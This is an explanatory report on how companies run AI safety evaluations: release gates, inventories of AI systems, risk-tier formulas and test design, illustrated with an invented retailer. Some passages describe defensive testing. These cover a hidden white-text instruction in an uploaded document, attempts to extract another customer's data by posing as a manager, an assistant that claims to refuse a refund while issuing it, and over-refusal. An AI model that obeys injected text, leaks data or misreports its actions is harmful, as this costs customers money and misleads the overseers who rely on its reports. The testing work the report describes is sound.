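# Running AI safety evaluations across a company: automation, cost and release decisions

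## What an AI evaluation is and why companies automate it

An AI evaluation is a repeatable test of how an AI system behaves, with a stated scoring method. Someone writes a set of tasks, runs the system on them, grades what it did and compares the score with a standard chosen in advance. The tasks can be simple, such as fifty questions about a shop's returns policy, or they can place an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as answering questions) in a mock-up of a company's network to see what it does. Companies use the scores to decide whether to release a system, restrict it or withhold it.

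According to *NLG Evaluation* (2026), a survey of how researchers test language-generating software, performance tests usually measure the average case, for which a representative sample is enough, while safety tests concern the worst case, including what happens when someone deliberately attacks the system. An assistant that answers 98% of questions correctly may be a good product, but safety testers need to know what it does in the other 2%.

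In an automated evaluation, software runs the tasks and grades the answers, often with a language model as the grader. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI measurement bodies, gives two reasons to automate: software can handle large numbers of results, and it applies similar tests consistently to different models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US standards agency, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". In another draft, NIST was still asking the public how to define "testing" and "evaluation".

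Two kinds of company run AI evaluations. Laboratories such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models. Many more firms, from retailers to software vendors, deploy systems built on those models.

### The model and the system around it

A customer who uses an online retailer's customer-service assistant interacts with a system of several parts. The core is a language model, a trained network that generates text in response to text, which the retailer rents from an AI laboratory. The system also includes the retailer's written instructions (the prompt), a search tool that fetches passages from the returns policy, a connection to the order database, permission to issue refunds, a filter for abusive language, and the staff who take over when the assistant can't resolve a request.

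Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 policy documents to distinguish AI models from AI systems. They define a model as trained parameters and an architecture, and a system as the model plus further components, including an interface. The European Commission similarly counts AI agents as systems under the EU's AI Act because they usually have some form of interface. In the Chinese AlienChat case, which Sun and colleagues recount, the court convicted the developers of a chat application over obscene output. It held them at fault, rather than the underlying model, because the components they had added had drawn out the behaviour.

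Testing the model alone means sending it a question directly and grading the reply. This cannot detect problems elsewhere in the product, such as a search tool that fetches last year's returns policy. The results may also be misleading, because models can behave differently when they run with other software.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how safety scores change when a model runs through a scaffold, which is software that organises the model's work. Gringras tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), first directly and then through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers in all. Two of the scaffolds each lowered the pooled safety score by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin Gringras had set beforehand as equivalent to no change. The third, which splits a task into pieces, gives them to separate workers and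 merges their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

Part of that drop may be a measurement effect. The cutting step removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions before the workers saw them, and Gringras found separately that switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open-ended form, each with its own scoring method, changes the score by about 5 to 20 points. The averages also hid large changes in opposite directions. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse with the task-cutting scaffold, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. A company therefore cannot calculate a correction for one model and apply it to another. It has to test each configuration, meaning the exact versions and settings of all the parts, held fixed during the test.

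*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports that safety scores fell when models gained the ability to look things up, and that extra safety instructions did not reliably restore them. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) finds that a model's output depends on how the user reaches it and on whether it can search. Published benchmark scores still help a firm choose which model to rent, but they are poor evidence that the finished product is ready. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) make this point in *AI Assurance*, drawing on their work at the consultancy Thoughtworks. They note that a model that leads the coding benchmarks may still break a financial firm's formatting rules.

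### Why ordinary software tests fall short

A conventional software test feeds in a fixed input and checks for one expected output. Badagi and colleagues give the example of an online checkout, where the order either goes through or doesn't. This method relies on the same input always producing the same output, but language models often give different outputs for the same input.

A model's outputs vary even with the randomness switched off. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent an open model the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature zero, the setting at which the model always picks its most probable next word. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began identically, but then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The main cause was server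 traffic. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding and can lead the model to pick a different word. The researchers could make all 1,000 answers identical, but the fix slowed processing, and a separate trial workload took 42 seconds instead of 26. It also requires control of the serving software, which a firm renting a model seldom has.

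Both birthplaces are correct, but a test that compared the text letter by letter would fail one of them. The grader therefore has to assess meaning, so it must be either a person or a judge model, which is an AI model that grades another system's outputs.

Variation matters more when the system takes actions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task, including 26 simulated airline customer-service requests. Models that could complete a task often failed on some of the runs, and many were sensitive to rewording of the instructions. The most common rule violation in the customer-service tasks was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models broke the rules markedly less often than older ones. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, show how an average success rate can mislead.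 If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds on 70% of attempts at rebooking a flight has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. Customers care about its chance of succeeding all three times, which is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%. Researchers write this measure as pass^k, with k = 3 in this case.

An engineer can often trace which functions an edit to ordinary software touches, but a sentence added to a prompt may affect anything the model does. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from April 2026. To make its coding assistant less wordy, the company added a prompt instruction limiting the length of replies. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm, and the company shipped the change on April 16. When users complained of declining quality, engineers removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations,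 one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction on April 20. A separate bug, which kept deleting the assistant's record of its own earlier reasoning, had passed code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Anthropic's automated tests did not include the ones that would have caught these faults, so running the existing suite more often would not have helped.

Changes can also come from outside. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, report that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security-related one the next, with no announced change to the model. They suspect a silent update, but their study was small and manual (25 prompts, three to five runs each), and ordinary run-to-run variation could explain a single failure equally well. They also cite better evidence: Anthropic acknowledged that routing errors had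 affected up to 16% of requests to that model in August 2025, while the interface stayed the same. Changes to a firm's own data can have a similar effect. If the retailer rewrites its returns policy, the search tool will fetch different passages and the assistant will give different answers, even though its code is the same.

### From a stated risk to a decision

An evaluation measures a system's behaviour. A control, such as a cap on refunds or a human approval, prevents, limits or detects harm. A release gate is a rule that turns test results into a decision to release, restrict or hold the system. El Filali and Bedar also distinguish evaluation from risk assessment. Assessing risk means working out what could go wrong, how badly, and what the organisation will not accept, while evaluation means finding out whether those failures happen and how often. In the process they describe, the organisation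 turns risks into requirements, tests the system against them, and uses the results to make a decision.

Here is that path for an invented company, a retailer with 120 AI systems, one of them a customer-service assistant.

1. **Risk.** The assistant might issue refunds that the returns policy forbids.
2. **Requirement.** The company decides that it will tolerate forbidden refunds in at most 2% of test runs. It also requires the assistant to grant at least 90% of legitimate requests, since an assistant that refused everybody would otherwise pass.
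3. **Runs.** Staff write 30 conversations in which a customer asks for a forbidden refund and 20 in which the request is legitimate. A test harness, the software that runs the tasks and records what happens, plays each conversation five times against a dummy payment system. That makes 250 runs, all on one configuration.
4. **Result.** The harness checks the payment log, because an assistant may write that it has refused a refund and issue it anyway. It finds 97 of 100 legitimate refunds granted, and 9 forbidden refunds in 150 runs, or 6%. All nine occurred in two conversations, in both of which the customer claimed that an employee had already promised the money.
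5. **Decision.** Six per cent exceeds two, so the gate holds the release.

The team then adds a control to the payment software, which now refuses any refund that an employee has not approved. Because this is a new configuration, the harness repeats all 250 runs. No unapproved refund goes through, and the company releases the assistant with that restriction. It still has to measure separately how many bad refunds its employees will approve.

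In practice, release gates usually combine several requirements. For an assistant that writes code, Chishti and colleagues outline a gate that requires a pass rate above 95% on database tasks, perfectly valid formatting, and no security violations. Scoring each category separately prevents a high average from hiding a security flaw. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they set the thresholds in their own trial by intuition.

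### What scale adds

A careful employee with a spreadsheet could run the refund test by hand, but the invented retailer has 120 systems. If each system changes once a month and needs 250 graded runs after each change, the company must grade 30,000 runs a month. At two minutes per run, that takes 1,000 hours, the full-time work of about six people. They would need to know returns law, payroll, medical leave and the other subjects the systems handle.

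Verint, a company whose software supports contact-centre staff, has more than a dozen products that use language models and has to replace the underlying models roughly every 12 months. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) write in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* that evaluating each replacement by hand would be prohibitively expensive. One of the products, a question-answering service, handles 5.3 million chats a month. When its model neared retirement, the team compared eleven candidates. Three assessors graded 146 answers by hand, and the team used those grades to estimate how often an automatic grader erred, then left most of the grading to software. The comparison showed that two candidates could not keep to the required output format and that another was about nine points less accurate than the old model on the company's own questions.

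Many developers seem to do much less. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) searched GitHub for changes that moved applications off models withdrawn by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and estimated that 82% came after the shutdown date. Not all of those applications had visibly broken. Reviewers who read a sample classed 40% of the late changes as repairs and 45% as planned work with no breakage mentioned. Only 4.5% of the developers' notes mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite, a set of tests for things that used to work. Developers do not write everything down, and public code includes many hobby projects, though Kim found that popular repositories were updated no more promptly than obscure ones. In one dog-breed identifier, the error-handling code hid the missing model completely, and the application answered "Golden Retriever" to everything. A monitor that checked only whether the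 service was responding would have missed the failure.

Managers who oversee many systems also struggle to compare their safety. If one team reports 94% on tests it wrote itself and another reports 88% on harder tests, nobody can tell from the scores which system is safer. Badagi and colleagues recommend that companies build test sets, graders and scoring software once and share them, because separate tools for every project become unsustainable. Shared tools make scores comparable where the tasks and grading rules match, but they do not justify combining all the results into one score. Gringras estimated the reliability of a single composite safety score at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.879, which is far too wide to base a release on.

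### Laboratories and deploying firms

A laboratory needs to know whether a new model could help someone do serious harm in any of the many ways people might use it. Anthropic's safety policy, which El Filali and Bedar quote, therefore defines evaluations as tests that give "early warning when a model is approaching a capability threshold". A deploying firm has a specific use in mind and wants to know whether the model will fail in that use, for example by mishandling customer refunds.

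A laboratory holds the model itself and can keep a version unchanged for as long as it likes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that a firm building on someone else's model may be unable to freeze the configuration it tested, because the vendor can update the model without the firm's involvement. Such an update can make the firm's evidence out of date.

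In most other respects, laboratories and deployers face the same problems. Their systems' outputs vary, a small change can alter seemingly unrelated behavior, and expert graders are scarce. Laboratories also sell products, so they have the deployer's problems as well as their own. The Claude Code faults of spring 2026 were all in the software and settings around Anthropic's models, and customers who called the models directly through the API were unaffected. Anthropic has since committed to running a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. A retailer needs to do the same kind of testing whenever it edits its refund assistant's instructions.

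## Listing the AI systems and deciding how much testing each needs

A company can only test the AI systems it knows about, so it starts by listing them in an inventory, with enough detail on each to decide how much testing it needs.

### What an entry records

Companies can borrow a template from the US government. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), which the White House budget office wrote for federal agencies, requires an entry for each use of AI rather than for each model. A retailer may rent one model and use it both to draft advertisements and to rank job applicants, and mistakes in those uses have very different consequences.

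Each entry in the federal inventory gives an identifier, a contact address, the system's stage of development, the problem it should solve, its outputs, vendor and data, and whether it handles personal information. For deployed uses that an agency classifies as high-impact, the agency answers nine more questions, including whether it tested the system before deployment, whether anyone independent reviewed it and whether people can appeal against its results. Agencies add an entry while the system is still in development, keep it for one more year after the system retires, and may not reuse the identifier.

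Testers also need to know how each system is configured. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) proposes a framework, eVal, for testing AI systems inside companies. Its record of a system includes the people who review the output as well as the software. If the inventory stores the current version of each part, the company can also see which test results are out of date.

Someone has to keep each entry current. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reports that the US Small Business Administration had used machine learning against loan fraud since at least 2021 but published its first AI inventory only in March 2026. Federal auditors recommended that the agency define who is responsible for reporting and write down the procedures.

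Agents make ownership harder to assign. When an agent does something harmful, the fault may lie with the model, whoever wrote the prompt, the owner of a tool the agent called or the manager who approved it. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) recommends naming owners for both systems and the connections between them, especially where one team's software treats another team's AI output as fact. The paper models how teams work instead of observing real ones, but it draws on public cases. In one, Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had invented a refund policy, was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable in 2024.

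### Finding the systems nobody registered

Many AI systems enter a company when a vendor adds a feature to software the company already owns, such as an accounting package or a video-call service. OMB tells agencies to list AI embedded in other products, whoever built it. It also accepts that listing every off-the-shelf feature separately would be impracticable, so it lets agencies report 20 common tasks collectively, such as summarising long reports or sorting email. Any high-impact use still needs its own entry. A company that groups common tasks this way should also list high-impact uses separately, because an employee can use the same office assistant to summarise a report or to shortlist job candidates.

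The company's records will reveal many of the remaining AI systems. Cloud bills and access keys show which teams call a model provider, and login records show which AI websites staff visit. The purchasing department can ask vendors to declare AI features at each purchase and renewal. A staff survey will find more, provided people can admit to using a tool without getting into trouble.

A company that runs two separate searches can also estimate how many systems both missed, using a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the invented retailer finds 90 systems in its records and 80 through a staff survey, with 60 on both lists. The survey found 60 of the 90 systems in the records, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all systems, the total is 80 ÷ ⅔, or 120. The combined list holds 110, so about ten are still missing. This estimate assumes that the two searches are independent.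 Both will miss a tool that an employee pays for privately and doesn't mention, so the true number may be higher.

### How complete real inventories are

Companies rarely publish their inventories, so the best data on completeness come from the US government. GAO, the federal audit office, reviewed inventories for fiscal year 2022 and found that only five of 20 agencies had given comprehensive information on every use of AI. The other 15 had gaps or errors, and two had listed items they later decided were not AI.

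The lists have since grown from 710 entries for 2023 to 3,611 for 2025, according to *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026). A Brookings Institution researcher told FedScoop, a news site on government technology, that the latest increase probably reflected better reporting, new uses and a sharp rise in NASA's numbers.

Longer lists still had large gaps in their entries for high-impact uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about risk controls. Das and colleagues found that 102 of these entries (44.9%) left the question about potential impacts blank, and 94 of the 102 came from the Department of Veterans Affairs. Someone may still have assessed these systems, but anyone relying on the inventory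 would have to ask.

The information in an entry often depended more on the department than on the system. The Department of Justice left the question about personal information blank in every 2024 entry that required an answer, then answered it in every such entry in 2025. Veterans Affairs' 2024 entry for a tool that scores patients' care needs listed the medical data and demographic variables the tool used, but the 2025 entry left those fields empty. A company can lose information in the same way if it overwrites old entries.

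Das and colleagues also traced 272 uses that agencies had placed in the top risk category in 2024. By 2025, 44 had left it, so agencies no longer had to answer questions about testing and monitoring them. Agencies moved 28 of the 44 to "not high-impact", a change that required no explanation, and gave none for 18 of them. Where the rules required a justification, the Department of Justice used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries. FedScoop later asked 28 agencies how they had met an April 2026 deadline to apply minimum risk practices to high-impact uses or stop using them. Some had applied the practices, some had reclassified uses, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline.

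Some of those reclassifications may have been correct, but changing a label is also the easiest way to satisfy a testing rule. Das and colleagues recommend permanent identifiers, saved versions and a stated reason for every reclassification. A company can go further and require approval from someone outside the team that runs the system.

### A formula for testing intensity

The risk tier fixes how much testing a system gets, so the company needs a consistent way to assign it. In eVal, Ali and colleagues rate each system's autonomy from 0 to 4 and the consequence of its errors from 1 to 4. They then average the two and round up:

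E = ⌈(autonomy + consequence) / 2⌉

The result is a testing level from 1 to 4, and each level includes the requirements of those below it.

- Level 1 requires graders to check at least 100 units of output against the permitted sources. A unit is whatever a reviewer would inspect, such as a sentence or a citation.
- Level 2 adds a measure of agreement between graders, at least two runs of each task, and confidence intervals, with the release decision based on the pessimistic end of the interval.
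- Level 3 adds pass^k for at least four attempts, a limit on the cost of each successful task, and a log of the steps the system took.
- Level 4 adds deliberate attacks, validation by independent people, and monitoring after release.

The formula works badly for systems that only answer questions. A chatbot that tells customers about refunds has an autonomy of 0 and, if its mistakes cost customers money, a consequence of 4, so the formula gives (0 + 4) / 2 = 2. Air Canada's chatbot would fit this description. Level 2 requires no attacks, independent validation or monitoring. No system with an autonomy below 3 can reach level 4, however much harm it could do.

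Ali and colleagues argue that their formula protects against this kind of mistake, because a high-consequence drafting assistant does not escape scrutiny on the grounds that it "only drafts". The formula does give such an assistant more testing than its autonomy alone would justify. But averaging still lets low autonomy offset severe harm, which makes sense only if someone catches the errors before they cause harm. A customer reading a chatbot's answer usually can't check it. Das and colleagues point out that in federal systems that rank cases, even where an employee makes the final decision, the ranking has already influenced which cases get a quick decision and which get close scrutiny.

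Adding the ratings makes mathematical sense if each step in autonomy makes harm ten times as likely and each step in consequence makes it ten times as severe. Expected loss is the probability of harm multiplied by its severity, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the sum of the ratings would track expected loss. However, eVal defines its ratings by descriptions such as "informs judgement", so the steps may not be equal.

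The simplest alternative is to take the higher of the two ratings. Each cell in the table below gives the level from eVal's average, followed by the level from the higher rating.

| Autonomy | Consequence 1: internal, reversible | 2: informs judgement | 3: alters records or decisions | 4: regulatory, customer or financial harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: answers questions | 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 4 |
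| 1: drafts text for people to edit | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 4 |
| 2: uses tools to look up data and check rules | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 4 |
| 3: takes several steps, with human checkpoints | 2 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 4 |
| 4: acts on other systems, with review afterwards | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 |

Using the higher rating moves the refund chatbot to level 4 but raises the number of combinations at that level from three to eight. Some of the extra testing would be wasteful. For example, an agent that books meeting rooms without asking anyone (autonomy 4, consequence 1) would need attack tests and independent validation, although its mistakes are easy to undo. A compromise is to keep the average but never let the level fall below the consequence rating. This puts the chatbot at level 4 and the room-booking agent at level 3.

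Either change makes the definition of consequence 4 matter more. eVal's definition covers customer or financial harm of any size, so almost every system that deals with customers could end up at the top level. A company has to write down what amount or kind of harm counts. There is little evidence on which rule identifies the riskiest systems. Ali and colleagues offer theirs as a proposal, and their bank pilot covered three workflows, all at level 2 or 3.

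Controls can change a system's rating. The retailer's refund assistant described earlier was at level 4 when it issued refunds by itself, with an autonomy of 4 and a consequence of 3. Once the payment software required an employee's approval, the assistant's autonomy and level both fell to 3. The lower level gives teams a good reason to add controls, but also a reason to add an approval step that nobody takes seriously. To guard against this, eVal counts reviewers as part of the system and measures how many errors they catch.

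### Rating many systems by questionnaire

A company with many systems will probably collect the ratings by questionnaire. Meta has done something similar for product changes on a far larger scale. In May 2025, the US broadcaster NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments (Allyn and Bond, 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*). Until then, human assessors had to approve an update before it reached billions of users. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what to do about them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. People review a project if it involves new risks or if the team asks for a review.

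Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Meta responded that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that it audits those decisions. But the internal documents showed that Meta was considering automating decisions about AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content.

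Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed the report in an interview with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, saying "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." In his account, people write the rules in advance, software applies them, and a person handles anything the software flags or the rules do not cover. This is compatible with the report, because people can write all the rules without reviewing most individual cases. The process then depends on whether the questionnaire identifies cases that the rules do not fit.

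Meta continued in the same direction in October 2025, when it cut jobs in its risk teams, more than 100 of them according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. The article quotes an internal memo from Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, about moving away from "bespoke, manual reviews". In March 2026, Protti (2026) wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* that AI was now at the core of the programme, where it finds the relevant legal requirements, fills in documents and looks for problems before launch. PYMNTS's *Meta Deploys AI to Accelerate and Enhance Risk Review During Product Development* reports that Protti maintained this strengthens human judgement and does not replace it.

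Settling the dispute requires knowing how often the automated route clears a product that a human reviewer would have stopped. Neither Meta nor its critics gave a figure in the 2025 exchange. Another company can measure this by having human reviewers rate a random sample of automatically cleared systems without seeing the automated result.

Microsoft also uses a questionnaire, but it has a separate review for severe harm. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) explains that employees answer a small set of factual questions and software then assigns the requirements. Nearly 2,500 generative AI cases went through this process between July 2025 and June 2026. Factual questions suit non-experts. For example, a product manager knows whether an agent can send email without approval, but may not know whether it is dangerous.

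A case goes to Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team if foreseeable use or misuse could do any one of the following:

- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict someone's human rights.

Microsoft's approach is closer to taking the higher of the harm and autonomy ratings than to averaging them. One severe harm is enough to trigger a review, whatever the system's autonomy, and high autonomy can also be enough. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, qualified for review because of its ability to act. Microsoft also has a list of restricted uses, and it cannot deploy another firm's AI application for any of them. The review team received more than 450 cases in the same twelve months and has processed over 1,900 since 2019. These counts measure how much reviewing the company does, but not how many risky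 products the questions failed to catch.

### Where the law requires testing

A company's own tiers do not determine its legal duties. The EU's AI Act bases duties on how a system is used, and the uses it classes as high-risk include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Ali and colleagues list the main obligations for high-risk systems as risk management, data governance, human oversight, accuracy and logging.

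These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change and took effect on 27 July 2026, attributes it partly to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the postponement as a general pause, since it covers only some of the Act's deadlines.

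Banks must also follow their supervisors' expectations on model risk, which cover quantitative methods in general. Ali and colleagues cite the US letter SR 11-7 and the Bank of England's statement SS1/23. Supervisors revise such guidance, so a US bank should confirm that SR 11-7 is still in force before designing tests around it. ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard for managing AI within an organisation, sets requirements for policies, objectives and continual improvement. Iyer notes that it does not specify how an engineering team should assign ownership or when to undo a change.

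### The invented retailer's 120 systems

The invented retailer uses eVal's average but never sets the level below the consequence rating. It groups the four levels into three risk tiers.

| Risk tier | Testing level | Systems | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 or 2 | 80 | A tool that drafts internal meeting notes |
| Middle | 3 | 30 | The invoice-dispute assistant |
| High | 4 | 10 | A tool that ranks job applicants |

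The invoice-dispute assistant handles 100,000 cases a year from business customers who think the retailer has billed them wrongly. It retrieves the invoice and the delivery record, checks them against the contract and proposes an outcome. It scores 2 for autonomy because it uses tools, and 3 for consequence because the outcome changes the customer's account. The formula gives (2 + 3) / 2 = 2.5, which rounds up to 3.

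The retailer reserves a consequence rating of 4 for harm it could not fix by correcting the account. One could still argue for a 4 here, since a wrong outcome costs somebody money. With a 4, eVal's average would still give level 3, but the retailer's own rule would move the assistant to the high tier.

The formula also leaves out volume. An assistant that handles 100 disputes a year would get the same level as this one, but at a 1% error rate it would produce one wrong outcome a year, while this one would produce 1,000. The retailer therefore records the annual number of cases next to the two ratings in every inventory entry.

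## Choosing the tests and setting the pass marks

A system's risk tier determines how much testing it gets, but not which tests. To choose the tests, a company names a harm, decides which system behavior counts as a failure, writes tasks that could trigger it, and sets a limit on how often it may occur. Companies that worked through these steps in Singapore in 2025 took so long to make the choices that they had limited time left to run the tests.

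### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the pilot in February 2025. They paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications. Twelve of the applications served the organisations' own staff and five served outside users.

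Each deployer chose the risks that mattered to it. Most worried about inaccurate or incomplete output. The next most common concerns were breaches of industry rules or company policy, and then unsafe content. Some teams started from a general list of AI risks and rated each one, which makes the choice easier to justify to a regulator. Others asked what would hurt the deployer and the people affected, which was faster. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm Aiquris called running tests and computing numbers "the easy part".

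Changi General Hospital's application reads medical reports, extracts the key facts and recommends how to monitor the patient. Standard summary scores may weight every fact equally, but a wrong polyp count in a colonoscopy report can make the whole summary useless. The testing firm SoftServe first compared the final output with a medical expert's answer, then added two checks inside the application. One compared the extracted facts with the expert's version. The other put those facts through the medical guideline's decision tree to see which recommendation should follow. With these checks, testers can tell whether the application misread the report or misapplied the guideline.

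Thirteen of the 17 struggled to find or generate suitable test data. Even the hospital, which had historical records, needed new annotations before it could use them in automated tests. Other teams had trouble with confidentiality, slow or restricted access to the application, and experts' limited time. Most testers used a few hundred cases, and many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours in total. The organisers did not ask for the test results, so the pilot is evidence of how companies test, but not of how safe their applications were.

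The organisers published draft guidance with the pilot's findings. It covered four risks: hallucination (invented or unsupported statements), undesirable content, data disclosure and adversarial prompts (inputs written to override a system's safeguards). The final version, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), added bias in decision-making. This voluntary guidance advises companies to set thresholds first, test the whole application, and then test its parts to find the cause of any failure.

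The pilot has since become a permanent programme. According to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), engagements last up to three months and end in a published case study or report, but do not grant regulatory approval. The Sandbox also considers lack of human oversight and effects on health and safety. Only three of the pilot's 17 applications used a model to direct an agent's work, and AI Verify Foundation's *Making AI Assurance Work in the Real World* now invites companies that deploy agents to join. IMDA leaves detailed methods for testing agents to later editions of the Starter Kit.

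### Three harms in the invoice-dispute assistant

The invented retailer's finance team names three harms for its invoice-dispute assistant.

The first is a wrong amount. The assistant might propose that a customer owes $1,840 when the correct amount under the contract is $1,480. Testers record a failure if the proposed amount differs from the correct one by more than a cent. When the delivery record is missing and nobody could work out the amount, the assistant should refer the dispute to an employee, and proposing any amount counts as a failure.

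A wrong amount can have several causes, and Badagi and colleagues list 15 failure types that help testers look for them. The search tool may have fetched the wrong contract (a retrieval failure), the model's answer may have contradicted the right contract (a grounding failure), or the model may have drawn a wrong conclusion from correct facts (a reasoning failure). The retailer's harness therefore saves the documents the assistant retrieved and the prices it used, as well as the final amount.

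The second harm is revealing another customer's data. The retailer adds an invented customer to the test database, with a distinctive phrase in the account notes. Testers then try to get that customer's prices by asking directly, asking innocent-looking follow-up questions, and posing as a manager. If the phrase appears in a reply, the software records a failure. IMDA calls such markers canary phrases. It also suggests counting the times a system agrees to reveal something but gets the details wrong, because the attempt is a warning sign.

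These tests have to cover every language the customers use. In the Singapore pilot, the testing firm Vulcan found that a manufacturer's chatbot could protect confidential information in English but fail to in Chinese. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) suggests one reason: in some languages, the AI did not seem to recognise that "special words" and "protected information" could mean the same thing.

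The third harm comes from an instruction hidden in an uploaded document. A customer could attach a delivery note with an instruction to approve a full credit, written in white text on a white background. To test for this, the retailer prepares pairs of documents that differ only in the hidden text and submits an ordinary dispute with each. It records a failure if the instruction changes the outcome. Because the assistant's outputs can vary even when the input is the same, the retailer runs each pair several times.

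eVal, the framework behind the retailer's risk tiers, would not require this third test, because the assistant's autonomy and testing level are each one step too low. But the people uploading the documents have money at stake, so the retailer adds the test. CREX, a start-up that estimates hotels' carbon emissions from invoices and electricity bills, identified a similar risk: someone might manipulate its system into reporting zero emissions.

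### eVal's six families of measures

An assistant that referred every dispute to an employee would avoid all three harms, so testers also have to measure what a system achieves. Ali and colleagues sort their measures into six families. The table gives one measure from each, with an invented example.

| Family | Example of a measure | In the invoice-dispute assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Hallucination rate: the share of factual sentences that the permitted sources do not support | It gives a delivery date that appears in no record |
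| Utility | Key-element capture: the share of the points an expert expects that the output contains | It explains the price and quantity but omits the discount, so it captures two points of three |
| Efficiency | Net time saved, counting the time people spend on review | A dispute takes 20 minutes by hand and 5 with the assistant and a reviewer, a saving of 75% |
| Reliability | pass^k: the probability of succeeding on all of k attempts | It gets a dispute right on four runs of five, so the estimate of pass^4 is 20% |
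| Assurance | Guidance recall: the share of breaches of mandatory policy that the system's own checking step flags | The check flags nine of ten drafts that leave out the customer's right to appeal |
| Oversight | Reviewer catch rate: the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers find | Reviewers find 10 of 20 planted wrong amounts |

The reliability figure is the share of four-run combinations in which every run passed. There are five ways to choose four runs out of five, and only one leaves out the failed run, so the estimate is one in five. eVal averages this figure over all the tasks.

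The definition of hallucination is so strict that even a true statement counts as unsupported if it comes from outside the permitted sources, because a reviewer has to be able to trace it. The paper's formula is flawed because it divides by all the sentences in the output, although the text describes a share of factual sentences. If a reply has two greetings and eight factual sentences, and one factual sentence is unsupported, the rate is 12.5% of factual sentences but only 10% of all sentences. Adding greetings would therefore improve an assistant's score without making it more accurate.

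Combining measures from different families can also reveal failures that a single measure would miss. An assistant can capture every key element by writing down everything it finds, so eVal also measures the share of irrelevant sentences. In eVal's pilot at a global bank, staff estimated that AI cut the average work of rewriting a procedure from 25 hours to 2.9 across seven documents. Nobody graded the fidelity of those rewrites, so a procedure that had lost a regulatory step would have counted as a success.

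At Changi Airport, testers measured false refusals, which are requests the chatbot turned down even though it was meant to handle them. The retailer needs a similar measure for disputes that its assistant refers to employees unnecessarily.

### Building the test set

The retailer starts with closed disputes, which show what customers really ask, and removes personal details. It cannot treat the old outcomes as correct answers, since the clerks made mistakes too. Random sampling finds few unusual cases. If 2% of disputes involve a foreign currency, a random sample of 300 will contain about six. The retailer can include more of these cases, as long as it gives each one less weight when it calculates the overall error rate.

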